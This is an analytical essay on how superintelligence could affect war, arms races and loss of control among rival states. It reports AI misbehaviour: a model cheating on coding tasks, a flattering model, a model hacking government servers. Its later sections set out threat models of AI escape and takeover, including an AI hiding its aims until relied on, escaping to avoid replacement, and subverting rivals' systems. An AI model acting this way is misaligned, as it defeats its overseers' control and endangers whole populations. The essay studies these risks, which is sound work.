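If *b* is 100 and *a* is 60, a government will strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If *a* is 10, it will strike once that likelihood passes 10%, even though it still thinks an attack is unlikely. Secure retaliation keeps the peace by bringing *a* close to *b*, so that a state gains almost nothing by striking first.

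Fear on one side can easily spread to the other. Suppose State A is sure that B doesn't want a war, but there is a 15% chance that B has misread A's military alert and is now frightened enough to strike. If A would strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 60%, it would wait. If its threshold were 10%, it would attack. B knows this, which gives B another reason to be frightened.

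Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe how Powell connected this danger with preventive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. The effect is like a large, sudden shift in power, except that it can happen overnight and in either direction. Neither side can credibly promise not to strike first tomorrow.

Bostrom uses the term "safe first strike" for worlds in which technology gives powerful states both the means to devastate civilization and a strong incentive to use them, as in the imagined Cold War with trackable submarines. With real nuclear weapons, the main reason to strike first is to escape the fear of being struck, but other reasons could appear. Some scholars think great powers have become more peaceful partly because conquest is less profitable than it was when wealth came mostly from land. Bostrom suggests that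 automated manufacturing could make physical resources more valuable again. Two states with superintelligence might then attack for profit as well as out of fear.

Superintelligence could lower *a* by making a disarming strike more effective. If leaders trusted an untested plan too much, it could also lower their estimate of *a* without changing *a* itself.

### Factories that build weapons and more factories

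Nuclear deterrence might be enough to prevent a first strike between equals if both sides had stable arsenals. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that automated arms production would remove this stability. He was thinking mainly of molecular machines that could copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. But advanced AI alone might have a similar effect, because a fully automated production system can also build more of itself, though much more slowly.

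In peacetime, states with such factories would own far fewer weapons than they could quickly make. If one state began an all-out build-up, the ratio of its weapons to its rival's would roughly double with each doubling the rival missed. At one doubling a month, a rival that noticed three months late would face eight times as many weapons as it had, and building at the same speed wouldn't close the gap. Gubrud thought a ratio of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

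Both sides would therefore have a reason to start building early and then to fight. A state with slightly worse technology might begin in secret, knowing that it would have to use its lead before its rival overtook it. Or a superpower might see a challenger building quickly and attack before the challenger caught up. Powell's model shows that even equal technology would provide little security, because a decision to mobilize could shift the balance of power as far in a few months as economic growth once did in decades.

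The build-up would slow as each side ran short of materials and energy, but the next stage might be worse. At sea and in orbit, where nobody owns the territory, the two sides' machines would mingle within close range of each other. Whoever attacked everywhere at once would have an advantage, because no warning can travel faster than light. A laser beam crosses the 30 kilometres between two satellites in a ten-thousandth of a second. A warning to a command post 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a thirtieth of a second, more than 300 times as long. As the machines multiplied, they would be closer together and there would be less time to react.

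Gubrud's argument depends heavily on how fast the factories can grow. If they double only once a year, a three-month head start is a small advantage, and the other side has plenty of time to notice and respond. Gubrud also accepted that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter an attack and doubted that politicians would have the nerve to try one, but worried about whether anyone, human or machine, would stay calm in a confrontation on this scale. If states later spread far enough into space, a first strike could not reach all of their forces, so it would be less attractive. That could take a long time, and the race to claim territory in space might cause a war before then.

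### Strengths and weaknesses that nobody can see

Satellites could at least count some of the new factories and weapons. A superintelligence's ability to plan a campaign or break into a network would be much harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that even researchers' tests of AI ability are imprecise and often inaccurate, which makes the overconfidence described in Fearon's first explanation of war more likely.

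A state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, a danger with no close equivalent when comparing tanks. The rival couldn't use this access to demand a better deal, because proving it existed would lead the victim to find and repair the flaw. A routine update might also remove the access at any time. Secret access of this kind is therefore much more useful in a surprise attack than in a negotiation.

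Discovering an intrusion could be just as dangerous. Suppose a superintelligence finds hostile code in its country's missile warning system during a crisis. The code may have been there for years to collect information, or the enemy may have installed it to prepare for an attack that night. Governments have usually tolerated spying, but here they might have very little time to decide whether the code was only for spying. The discovery would raise *q*, and doubt about the country's own ability to retaliate would make waiting riskier.

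Human leaders might not get to decide whether to strike. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns of a "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging and most of them recovered within about half an hour. In a flash war, one side's automated systems react to an apparent threat, the other side's systems react to that, and the exchange does serious damage before anyone understands it. Leaders in past crises had at least a little time to talk and learn what the other side intended, but a hotline would be much less useful if the fighting took seconds.

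Stock exchanges can stop trading when prices fall too fast, and they can cancel some of the trades. No one could halt fighting between two states in this way unless both had agreed to it beforehand. A flash war would also require governments to let machines fight back without human approval. Governments could refuse, but a state that required human approval for every response might be more exposed to a surprise attack.

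Mueller, by contrast, rejects the idea that wars start by accident, because he thinks the historical evidence against it is strong. When leaders have gone to war after accidents and misunderstandings, they chose to do so. This is reassuring about governments that keep the decision for themselves, but it is weak evidence about fully automated forces, because no two countries have yet faced each other with them. Machines can already commit hostile acts that no leader ordered. In September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, writing in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), used the case to show how an AI system could act aggressively towards another country without a political decision.

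### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can test how today's AI systems behave in a crisis, although none is a superintelligence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest between a rising and a declining power, a struggle for a regime's survival and a standoff in which each side feared a first strike.

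On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

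At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% someone threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After one side took a nuclear step, such as an alert or a strike, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

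GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In open-ended games against the other models, it was cautious and lost every time. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In one of these games, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. The deadline gave the losing side much the same motive to escalate as a declining state that expects to be helpless by a certain date.

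The models also reacted very differently to the fear of a first strike, which suggests that which model is playing could matter as much as the balance of forces. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude reasoned on turn 4 that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it reduced the tension. Gemini had chosen all-out nuclear war by turn 4 in the same scenario.

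These results are a poor guide to how often real crises would turn nuclear, because the games rewarded winning and nobody died in them. Payne also couldn't separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. In every game about rising and declining powers, the models wrote about acting before the balance shifted, but the instructions had told at least one side that its opportunity might not come again. Still, Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The change in GPT-5.2 is the most worrying result for a government that plans to take advice from an AI, because a system that had seemed cautious in a hundred exercises might give very different advice when told that time was running out.

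### Governments that held back

Governments have often considered preventive attacks and rejected them. In 1950, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, NSC 68, a policy paper for President Truman, argued against attacking the Soviet Union while America was still ahead, on the grounds that the attack would not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. Eisenhower's administration ruled out preventive war again a few years later. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities, perhaps with Soviet help, but then let the first Chinese test go ahead. After border clashes in 1969, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but no attack followed.

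Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these attacks fit the bargaining model. But the model doesn't explain every case of restraint. The United States decided not to strike China in 1964, even though China had no bomb yet either.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might hold back from a preventive war over AI. Politicians who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

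The first of these reasons applies only during the race to build superintelligence, since politicians who had used one for ten years would not think it was science fiction. The second would probably grow stronger over time, as states copied their systems and protected them. The third would last as long as the threat of nuclear retaliation did, although a rival's project might look much more dangerous once everyone had seen what the previous one could do.

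A government that knows its chances are poor may still attack if waiting looks worse. Mueller points to Japan, which attacked the much stronger United States in 1941. Japan's leaders were choosing between a war they would probably lose and an American oil embargo that was making them weaker every month. Mueller thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI, so it would help to make peace look better as well as to make war look worse.

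Rendall and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war at between one in three and even. This is far higher than the 2.3% risk that would be worth accepting over a piece of land, so leaders may care much more about the balance of power than simple examples suggest. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could add to the danger.

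During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers could see the missile sites in photographs, and the Soviet Union could ship the missiles home. It did so after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A similar deal over superintelligence would be harder to make, because a state can't convincingly give up software it can copy or an idea its scientists already understand.

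Very fast shifts in power have also been rare in history. No nuclear-armed state has started a major war to stop another from growing stronger, but arsenals and economies took years or decades to grow. The record is therefore good evidence that nuclear rivals can live with slow changes, and much weaker evidence of what they would do if one of them might become 64 times as capable within six months.

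### Whether better information would help

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the same collection as Brundage and Mueller that AI could make war less likely. She thinks most crises escalate because governments misread each other's signals, intentions and limits. An AGI could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and warn leaders about effects they had not considered. If several countries tested their plans with broadly compatible systems, they might expect the same moves to have the same consequences, even if they disagreed about everything else.

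Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long wait before AGI, when everyone knows that something powerful is coming but not who is close to building it. A faster race could be safer if governments could see roughly how far along each rival was. Kreps admits that some governments may be tempted to hide their progress, and that a wrong forecast could do great harm if leaders trusted it too much.

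A world of several superintelligences might not be as clear as Kreps hopes, because each would still be improving, probably in secret, and each government could deceive the others more skilfully. Payne's games also suggest that seeing a danger isn't always enough to avoid it. In one, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike, but still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2's next move led to all-out nuclear war.

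Better forecasts would help most with Fearon's first cause of war. Two governments that agreed on who would win could agree on a deal, and a government that knew its rival was only conducting an exercise would have no reason to strike first. Better forecasts would help much less with the commitment problem, because a declining state can want a war even when it understands its situation correctly. Its superintelligence might correctly predict, for example, that its rival would be unbeatable in eight months. Delaney thinks transparency would probably reduce the chance of war on balance, but warns that a country could become more frightened as it learned more about its adversary's AI.

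## How an arms race wears down each state's caution

A government that fears a rival's AI but doesn't attack will probably improve its own, and the rival will then have the same reason to improve again. States that each own a superintelligence could go on like this for decades, and they would have to bring each new version under control. Suppose each upgrade carries an independent 1% risk of losing control. A state that made 100 upgrades would have a 63% chance of losing control at least once. If two states each made 100 upgrades, the chance that at least one of them would lose control is 87%. If careful testing cut the risk to 0.1% per upgrade, those figures would be 10% and 18%. But a state in a race may feel it has no time for careful testing.

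In an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong note that an accident could harm everyone, while most of the gains go to whoever is ahead. They also describe several ways to gain speed by giving up safety. With more computing power, an AI can think faster or run many more copies of itself, but people can no longer supervise it in detail. An AI that acts at that speed also needs very general decision rules, which make it harder to predict. The states most likely to take the lead are those that are most optimistic or careless about the risks. If two governments each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing that a dangerous upgrade is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead with it is 36%.

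### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

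If the winner's AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. In a disaster, every team gets 0. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose State A has a capability of 0.8, State B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it on average. Letting A win would be worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so B would cut its precautions and win. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.6, where B can expect 0.3 whether it wins or loses and so has no reason to cut further. A then wins the race, but with a 40% chance of disaster.

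The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 would raise the chance of disaster to 70%. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions, even if they disliked each other only slightly.

The teams in this example know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even its own. The table gives the average chance of disaster if capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

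| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and so will one that knows a rival is close behind, but a team without this knowledge has less reason to. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

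All these risks fall if capability matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 1, two teams face a risk of 0%, 8% or 23%, depending on what they know. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams can even make the race safer, because a weak team is then unlikely to win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Trust and sharing would suit rival states too, but if they all merged their projects, there might no longer be independent powers to balance one another.

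### When luck helps to decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this model but drop the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version two states compete, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the equations give a safety level of

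*s* = 2 / (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.9, both states choose complete safety if *m* is 2, but a safety level of only 0.22 if *m* is 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite, so equal rivals take no precautions. States are more careful when luck plays a larger part in the race, because cutting corners may not win it.

The two models disagree about whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's strength. In the 2013 model, when enmity is at its maximum, such openness is never safer than each side knowing only its own strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can help or harm, because states may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, openness was more dangerous only when *m* was above about 6. This gives some support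 to Kreps's hope that a visible race would be calmer, but only for races that a small lead doesn't decide.

The models also give different results for close races. In the 2013 model, a wider gap between rivals always makes the leader safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. So it would be unwise to base policy on the claim that evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous, or on the opposite claim.

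In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. This may suit the race to build the first superintelligence, but not a world in which several states already run their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. It is more dangerous because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In another version, some governments mind a disaster less than others, as autocracies might. Those governments take more risks, and a democracy racing against one takes fewer precautions in response.

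The history of the atomic bomb fits the idea that decisive races are more dangerous. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and research had become secret. Edward Teller and some colleagues had calculated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. They still worried that it might, but the United States went ahead and tested one in 1945.

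In the missile race of the 1950s, secrecy led the United States to overestimate its rival. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. America hurried to catch up, then discovered in 1961 that the Soviets had four such missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are a weak test of it. The missile case is also better evidence that fear speeds up a race than that speed causes accidents.

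### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that the first state to finish will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect three dangers: rivals may attack a state before it finishes building its superintelligence, the state may lose control of the superintelligence, and the few people who direct it may become powerful enough to overthrow the government.

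If an AI could give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its own state's army. And a state would probably gain such an advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could copy or stop slower progress. That speed would leave little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

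Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

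The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival wouldn't race. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects to control its superintelligence, and doesn't worry about what its own officials would do with it, could easily put the value that high.

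Fear could also make a government race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China would build one if America didn't. If America considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one.

### Racing after everyone has arrived

Katzke and Futerman accept that if deterrence still works after superintelligence, there is no decisive advantage to win. Much of the trap and the strongest reason to race would then disappear once several states had superintelligence. In the race models' terms, a state that lost one round would still be safe, so its enmity would be lower. If enmity fell from 0.9 to 0.1 while *m* stayed at 10, two equal states would raise their safety level from 0.22 to 1.

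Small losses can add up, though. If each upgrade makes a superintelligence 5% more capable, missing one hardly matters, but a state that misses 20 in a row ends up with 38% of its rival's capability. A government that looks far enough ahead may therefore treat even a minor upgrade as part of a contest it must not lose. And if an upgrade might set off another burst of rapid progress, the next version could bring a decisive advantage, and states would be back in the same trap.

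An arms race would also be harder to escape once states already had superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary AI work, and because nothing yet depends on superintelligence. Neither reason would hold for a state whose superintelligence already ran its factories and air defences. Inspectors checking whether that state was training a successor might have to look at nearly everything its government wanted to hide.

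### Shorter tests and weaker promises

No state has a superintelligence yet, so the best current evidence of corner-cutting comes from companies. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition was already leading companies to cut corners by 2025. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported outside testing that lasted a few days to a few weeks.

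Some of this may reflect better testing methods. But Brundage argues that, in that case, companies should have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if others did.

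In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this with plans it would follow regardless of what other companies did, and a list of stricter measures it recommended to the whole industry. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

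In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that it won't cause a catastrophe. But this promise applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic separately promises to match its competitors' safeguards if all of them have strong ones. The policy is close to the 2013 model's prediction that the leader will be as careful as its lead allows.

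Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed tests that couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that competitive pressure is an oversimplified but not wrong explanation, and that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. The original policy had also done some good by example, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its publication in 2023.

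Precautions also matter inside the laboratory, because companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) cites the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often failed to apply safeguards to this internal use. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the blogger annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum of ten days of testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a company may use a new model internally.

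Testing each new version of a superintelligence for 90 days before using it would put a state at little disadvantage if every other state did the same. But if an equally advanced rival didn't wait, the state that did would in effect be three months behind. Faster progress makes that delay a bigger disadvantage, and it also makes testing more necessary.

There is some evidence that competitors can slow down together. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of such evaluators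 and the quality of their methods. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to the slowdown.

Governments can make testing AI models harder or easier with one decision. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but by October it had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

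This evidence shows that companies relax some precautions under pressure, but states may behave differently. A government doesn't have to please investors, and it can order every laboratory in the country to slow down. But it may also fear losing far more than a company does, because falling behind could lead to foreign rule rather than bankruptcy.

### Reasons to stay careful

A state would suffer from its own accidents, which should make it more careful. Suppose an upgrade is worth 5 to its owner and has a 2% chance of an accident that would do 200 in damage to the owner and 200 to its rival. The owner's expected loss is 4, so it goes ahead, although the two states' combined expected loss is 8, more than the upgrade is worth. If the accident would do 300 in damage to the owner, its expected loss would be 6 and it would not go ahead. Self-interest therefore prevents the worst gambles but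 allows many that are bad for the world. The race models already include this deterrent, since a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet their teams still cut corners.

Control also has military value, because a general can't use an army that may not obey. One reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected to the 2013 model, arguing that teams would need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. Stafford and colleagues likewise treat investments in safety and progress as complements. Brundage adds that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, just as each wants the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. Rivals might even share better methods of control, if these didn't also make the AI more powerful.

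States will probably invest in the kind of control they can see working. If a drone fleet attacks the wrong targets in an exercise, its owner will fix the fault. But Shulman and Armstrong warn that an AI could appear benevolent in safety tests while it is weak, then cause great harm once it is powerful. Guarding against that might take months and make no visible difference to the next exercise, so a state in a hurry would be tempted to cut this work first.

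### Whether a secure deterrent ends the race

A state that can already deter an attack may not need to match its rival. For about half a century after its first nuclear test in 1964, China kept no more than a few hundred warheads, while the superpowers had tens of thousands between them. Britain and France have also kept small arsenals. Shulman and Armstrong note that a state slightly behind in military robots could rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter or defend against the leader. If the same were true of superintelligence, a state could skip a risky upgrade, or test it for two years, and still be safe from conquest.

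The superpowers' record is less encouraging. It shows that governments may not choose restraint even when a secure deterrent makes it safe enough. Both sides had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s, but the Soviet Union went on to increase its arsenal from about 6,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. Both wanted to protect allies, limit the damage if war came and avoid looking weak.

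A small arsenal is also enough only while it can survive an attack and get past the enemy's defences. China has been expanding its arsenal since about 2020, and many analysts think American missile defences and precise conventional weapons are part of the reason. A state with a superintelligence could ignore a rival's better economic planning or faster drug research, but not a possible new way to find its submarines. It would have to keep improving whatever protected its deterrent, and if it couldn't tell what the rival's upgrades were for, it might feel forced to match them all. Simple retaliatory forces that didn't depend on the newest superintelligence would ease this pressure, as long as a rival's newest superintelligence couldn't defeat them.

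## What happens when one state loses control

Deterrence between governments works by threatening things they could lose, such as cities, armed forces and leaders. A superintelligence that has escaped its government's control may have nothing comparable to lose. It could keep copies of itself in dozens of countries, including those that want to destroy it, and it might not care what happened to the people who built it. Other states could still bomb the country it came from, but they would be punishing people who no longer controlled it. They could also threaten the computers and power stations it needs, but this would deter it only if it thought they could find nearly all of them.

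Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races lacked. An escaped superintelligence could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy. Every state would then lose its independence, including those that had kept perfect control of their own superintelligences.

Each state therefore depends on the others to be careful. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described "weakest-link" problems of this kind in 1983, using the example of a low-lying island where each citizen maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch and floods everyone. Suppose four states each run a 2% risk of losing control and a fifth runs a 30% risk. The chance that at least one fails is 35%. Halving the careless state's risk would reduce that chance to 22%, while eliminating the risk in all four careful states would reduce it only to 30%.

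### Five controllers or one

Now suppose that all five states are equally careful, and that each has a 10% chance of losing control over some period. The chance that all five keep control is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one loses it is 41%. That is about four times the risk for a singleton with one superintelligence and the same 10% chance of losing control.

But if a singleton lost control, there would be nobody left to stop its superintelligence. If one of five states failed, the other four would usually still have working superintelligences, because two or more states would fail only 8% of the time. Let *p* be each state's chance of failure, *n* the number of states and *c* the chance that the others contain any given failure. Then

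chance of an uncontained failure = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If five states each have a 10% risk of losing control, they must contain about 79% (*c*) of failures to keep the overall risk of an uncontained failure at 10%, the same as with one controller. Each additional state raises the share they must contain.

| Number of states | Chance that at least one fails | Uncontained failure, if states contain 50% | Uncontained failure, if states contain 90% | Containment needed to match one controller |
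|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 2% | 49% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% | 90% |

The comparison assumes that a singleton would be exactly as careful as each of the rival states. Competition makes states less careful, and a singleton has no competitors, so it might reduce its risk to 2%. Five states with a 10% risk each would have to contain 96% of failures to be as safe. But the singleton might instead grow careless, because no outsider could criticise it or show it a better method. If its risk rose to 20%, the five states would need to contain only 56% of failures.

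A singleton might also be able to contain failures, for example by running several separate superintelligences that monitor one another. If this contained half of its failures, its risk would fall from 10% to 5%, and the five states would have to contain 90% of theirs to match it.

The formula also counts a contained failure as harmless. But the other states might stop an escaped superintelligence only after it had killed millions of people, or after their efforts to stop it had started a war. A world of five states would go through such episodes far more often than a world with one controller, even if it survived them all.

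### Failures with a common cause

So far the calculation has treated the five failures as independent. They might not be, because rival states may build very similar systems. Spies steal models, companies train on the outputs of competitors' models, and researchers everywhere read the same papers. If all five states used the same method of control and it had a hidden flaw, all five could lose control in the same month.

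In the extreme case, where all five states always fail together, the chance of at least one failure drops from 41% to 10%. But no state is left to contain the failure, so the world is as dangerous as it would be with one controller.

A mix of shared and independent risk is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all five states fail at once, and the rest of each state's 10% risk is independent. If the states can contain 90% of separate failures, the shared flaw raises the chance of an uncontained failure from 4.9% to 7.5%. Even if they could contain every separate failure, the 5% risk from the shared flaw would remain. But if they can contain only half of separate failures, the shared flaw lowers the chance of an uncontained failure from 23% to 17%, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. Using different methods therefore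 makes the world safer only if states are good at containment.

Sharing the best method of control would reduce each state's risk, but any flaw left in the method would affect every state. Sharing could still be worthwhile. If a shared method cut each state's risk from 10% to 3%, and all of the remaining risk was common to the five states, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 3%. That is lower than if the five used different methods, each with a 10% risk.

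An escaped superintelligence might also cause other states to lose control of theirs. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading AI systems with clever inputs. If an escaped superintelligence had an independent 30% chance of turning each of the other four against its owner, the chance that all four would stay under their owners' control would be only 24%.

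### Why an escape may be hard to contain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks out-of-control AIs would have advantages over obedient ones. In a passage Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes argues that they could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. They also wouldn't need to get different groups of people to work together. An obedient superintelligence might know how to stop an escaped one within an hour but have to wait days for governments to agree on the plan.

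*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal limits on defenders. A company that sells AI security can do little outside its clients' own computers. Police can act only within their country, and usually only after somebody has broken a law. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but the paper warns that other governments may treat such operations as acts of war. Defenders do have some advantages, because they can openly use money, staff and communications, and officials and the public are more likely to cooperate with them.

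These legal limits would restrain a government less than a company, since a government can change its own laws in an emergency. Borders would be a greater obstacle. If a superintelligence that had escaped from State A was running on computers in State B, State C would have to persuade B to destroy those computers, or attack them itself and risk a war with B while the superintelligence was still loose.

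Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers of protection, an approach known as the Swiss cheese model because each layer covers some of the holes in the others. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attempts, an attacker that has to get through all three succeeds only 0.8% of the time. But an attacker may need to succeed in only one field, such as biological weapons or hacking. If there are three such fields, and the defenders have an 80% chance of winning in each, the attacker wins in at least one 49% of the time. Biology is a particular worry because it already strongly favours the attacker.

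The timing of the escape could matter more than any of this. An AI might break out of a laboratory while it is still fairly weak and try to spread quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model which expects its developers to replace it within months can't wait until it is sure of winning. States that upgraded their superintelligences often could therefore see several premature escape attempts. Those would be the easiest to contain, and they would warn every government of the danger.

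In the other scenario, the AI hides its aims and waits until State A relies on it for almost everything. By then it might direct A's factories, air defences and missiles, and A's leaders might not know they had lost control of it. To contain it, the other states would have to defeat a great power's whole arsenal, possibly while A's government insisted that nothing was wrong. A 79% success rate seems achievable if the AI escapes early, but very optimistic if it escapes late.

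### Superintelligences that take humanity's side

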